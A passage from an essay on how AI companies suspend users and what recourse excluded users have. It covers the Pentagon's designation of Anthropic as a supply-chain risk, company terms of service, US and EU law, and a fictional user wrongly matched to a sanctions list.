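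The majority thought the Pentagon gave Anthropic enough process by notifying it promptly after the exclusion and letting it object then, because officials had to act quickly. It also found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that under the ruling a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

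Lin makes the better case for advance notice, since one letter from Anthropic could have refuted the memo's main claim. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped that claim before the D.C. Circuit, which relied instead on Anthropic's training of Claude and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude from its own systems and its contractors' military work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

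### What the companies' terms promise

Anthropic does not owe its users the advance notice that it sought from the Pentagon. Its 2025 consumer terms let it suspend or end access without notice if it believed a user had broken them. According to its help page, safeguards staff can investigate further if a banned user fills in an appeal form. The page sets no deadline and does not promise reasons. Users must log in with the banned account to reach the form, so someone whose login has been stolen and changed might be unable to appeal.

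OpenAI reserves similar powers. Its usage policies, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Account Enforcement and Suspension Authority*, let it disable access and report users to the police "where we deem it appropriate". Its terms of use of December 2024 allowed it to close an account if the user broke the rules, if the company was legally obliged to, or if the use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI or anyone else. The last ground let OpenAI ban someone who had broken no specific rule. Users could appeal through customer support.

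A lawsuit is rarely worth the trouble. The same OpenAI terms limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the past year, and required private arbitration for most disputes with American users.

### Discrimination by nationality

American law protects people against discrimination by national origin more often than against discrimination by citizenship. The Supreme Court separated the two in 1973, when it ruled that an employer who refused to hire non-citizens had not discriminated by national origin. The federal law on hotels, restaurants and other public places covers national origin but not citizenship, and courts disagree about whether it applies to websites. Another federal law, Section 1981, gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts that white citizens have. Courts are split on whether it applies to private companies that refuse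 non-citizens.

California's Unruh Act is much stronger. It covers businesses of every kind, including online ones, and forbids discrimination by citizenship and immigration status as well as national origin. A successful plaintiff can recover at least $4,000 for each violation. The act makes an exception where federal law requires a business to check immigration status and discriminate on that basis. Anthropic might have relied on this exception if it had been able to exclude only foreigners in June 2026, though the order's legality was in doubt.

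Anthropic's regional ban is easier to defend than a ban based on passports would be, because it treats a Chinese citizen in San Francisco like anyone else there. If a Russian living in Los Angeles lost her account after showing her passport, she could have a good claim under California's Unruh Act, but she would have to prove why the company closed the account. The Russian in New Zealand who complained in October would probably have no claim, since the act protects only people within the state's jurisdiction.

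### The European rules and their limits

Users in the European Union have more rights. Where the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows a fully automated decision that significantly affects someone, the company must usually let that person ask for a human reviewer, give their side and contest the result. A reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes is not enough. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that the staff involved in Uber's deactivation of some drivers had little more than a symbolic role.

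The person can also ask how the software reached its decision. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give them to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling could help a user who has lost a similarly priced chatbot subscription, if a court agreed that the loss affected them significantly. These rights to contest a decision do not apply if a human really made it.

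The Digital Services Act gives excluded users limited protection. A hosting service that suspends an account because of content the user supplied must state the facts, the rule it applied and whether it used automated detection. This duty may not cover a ban for living in a restricted country or resembling a listed person. Larger online platforms must also offer a free complaint procedure, with human involvement, for six months after a decision. That requirement applies only to services that spread users' content to the public, which a private chat does not do.

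The EU's Geo-blocking Regulation may help some people who are excluded because of their nationality. It forbids sellers of services such as cloud storage to treat customers differently because of their nationality or place of residence within the EU, unless the law requires it. A Russian citizen living in Berlin is a protected customer. The regulation does not mention a company's owners, so a Berlin start-up with a Chinese parent would have trouble using it against Anthropic's ownership rule.

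### One person, wrongly flagged

Karim Haddad, a fictional physiotherapist in Hamburg, shares his name and year of birth with a man on the Treasury's SDN list. Because so few people are listed, most such matches are false. An AI company's software flags him, and the company closes his paid account and emails him that he breached its terms. Anthropic's help page does not list sanctions matches among its grounds for bans, so a user in his position would have no reason to suspect one. He appeals by defending his chats, which were not why the company banned him.

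The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, cannot help Haddad much. It considers removal requests from people on the list, and Haddad is not on it. It also does not confirm to companies that a match is false.

Haddad's best route is a GDPR request for his data and an explanation of the decision. The company normally has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complicated. If the answer reveals the match, he can send a copy of his passport, and a reviewer could clear him in minutes. If the company refuses, he can complain to the data protection authority. If he has heard nothing from the authority after three months, he can go to court, but a final decision could take more than a year.

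If Haddad lived in Ohio, his rights would depend on who had done the screening. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because the credit bureau TransUnion had reported him as a possible match with the SDN list. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a seller who refuses a customer because of such a report must name the agency that supplied it, and the agency must normally investigate a dispute within 30 days. If the AI company did its own matching, Haddad would have neither right. Ramirez led a class action over the false alerts, but in 2021 the Supreme Court let only 1,853 of its 8,185 members claim damages for them, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to anyone.

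If the same confusion arose when Haddad flew to Chicago, he could apply to the US government's redress programme with copies of his documents. The programme gives travellers a number to add to later bookings, so that the government's software can distinguish them from a listed person with the same name. As a German living in Germany, he would have no right to know whether he himself was on the No Fly List. Still, one application covers every airline, whereas he would have to clear his name separately with each AI company that confused him with the listed man.

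### Speed, secrecy and public standards

AI companies have good reasons to ban users before hearing from them. A distiller who received advance notice could use the time to finish collecting answers, and a detailed explanation would help him avoid the next ban. Hearing each of the 11.4 million account holders Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 for five minutes would have taken 950,000 hours, or about 1,000 full-time staff for those six months. A private company is also generally free to choose its customers, and those it turns away can go to a competitor.

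That freedom is harder to accept when only a few companies offer the strongest models, and a person who loses access may also lose work. American courts have faced the same problem with electricity. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that a privately owned utility did not owe a customer due process before it cut her off, even though it had a near-monopoly. Four years later it ruled that a city-owned utility did owe its customers notice and a way to dispute their bills. If people want private AI companies to meet that standard, legislators will have to impose it, as many American states did with private utilities.

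A government may be more involved in a refusal than the refused customer can see. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had reportedly approved, an applicant would have heard only from OpenAI, and officials had not issued a formal decision that the applicant could challenge in court.

A workable standard could let companies ban users immediately and keep their detection methods secret. It would require them to tell the user the general reason for the ban, have a person review any appeal within a fixed time, and let the user download their data while they wait. About one in ten appeals to Anthropic succeeds, so a deadline would help many people. The main argument against promising a careful answer to every appeal is that most of the work would go into appeals that fail.

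Secrecy is least justified in sanctions matching. The government publishes the SDN list, so a man on it learns little when a company tells him that his name matched. Haddad would learn from the same message that he needs to send his passport.
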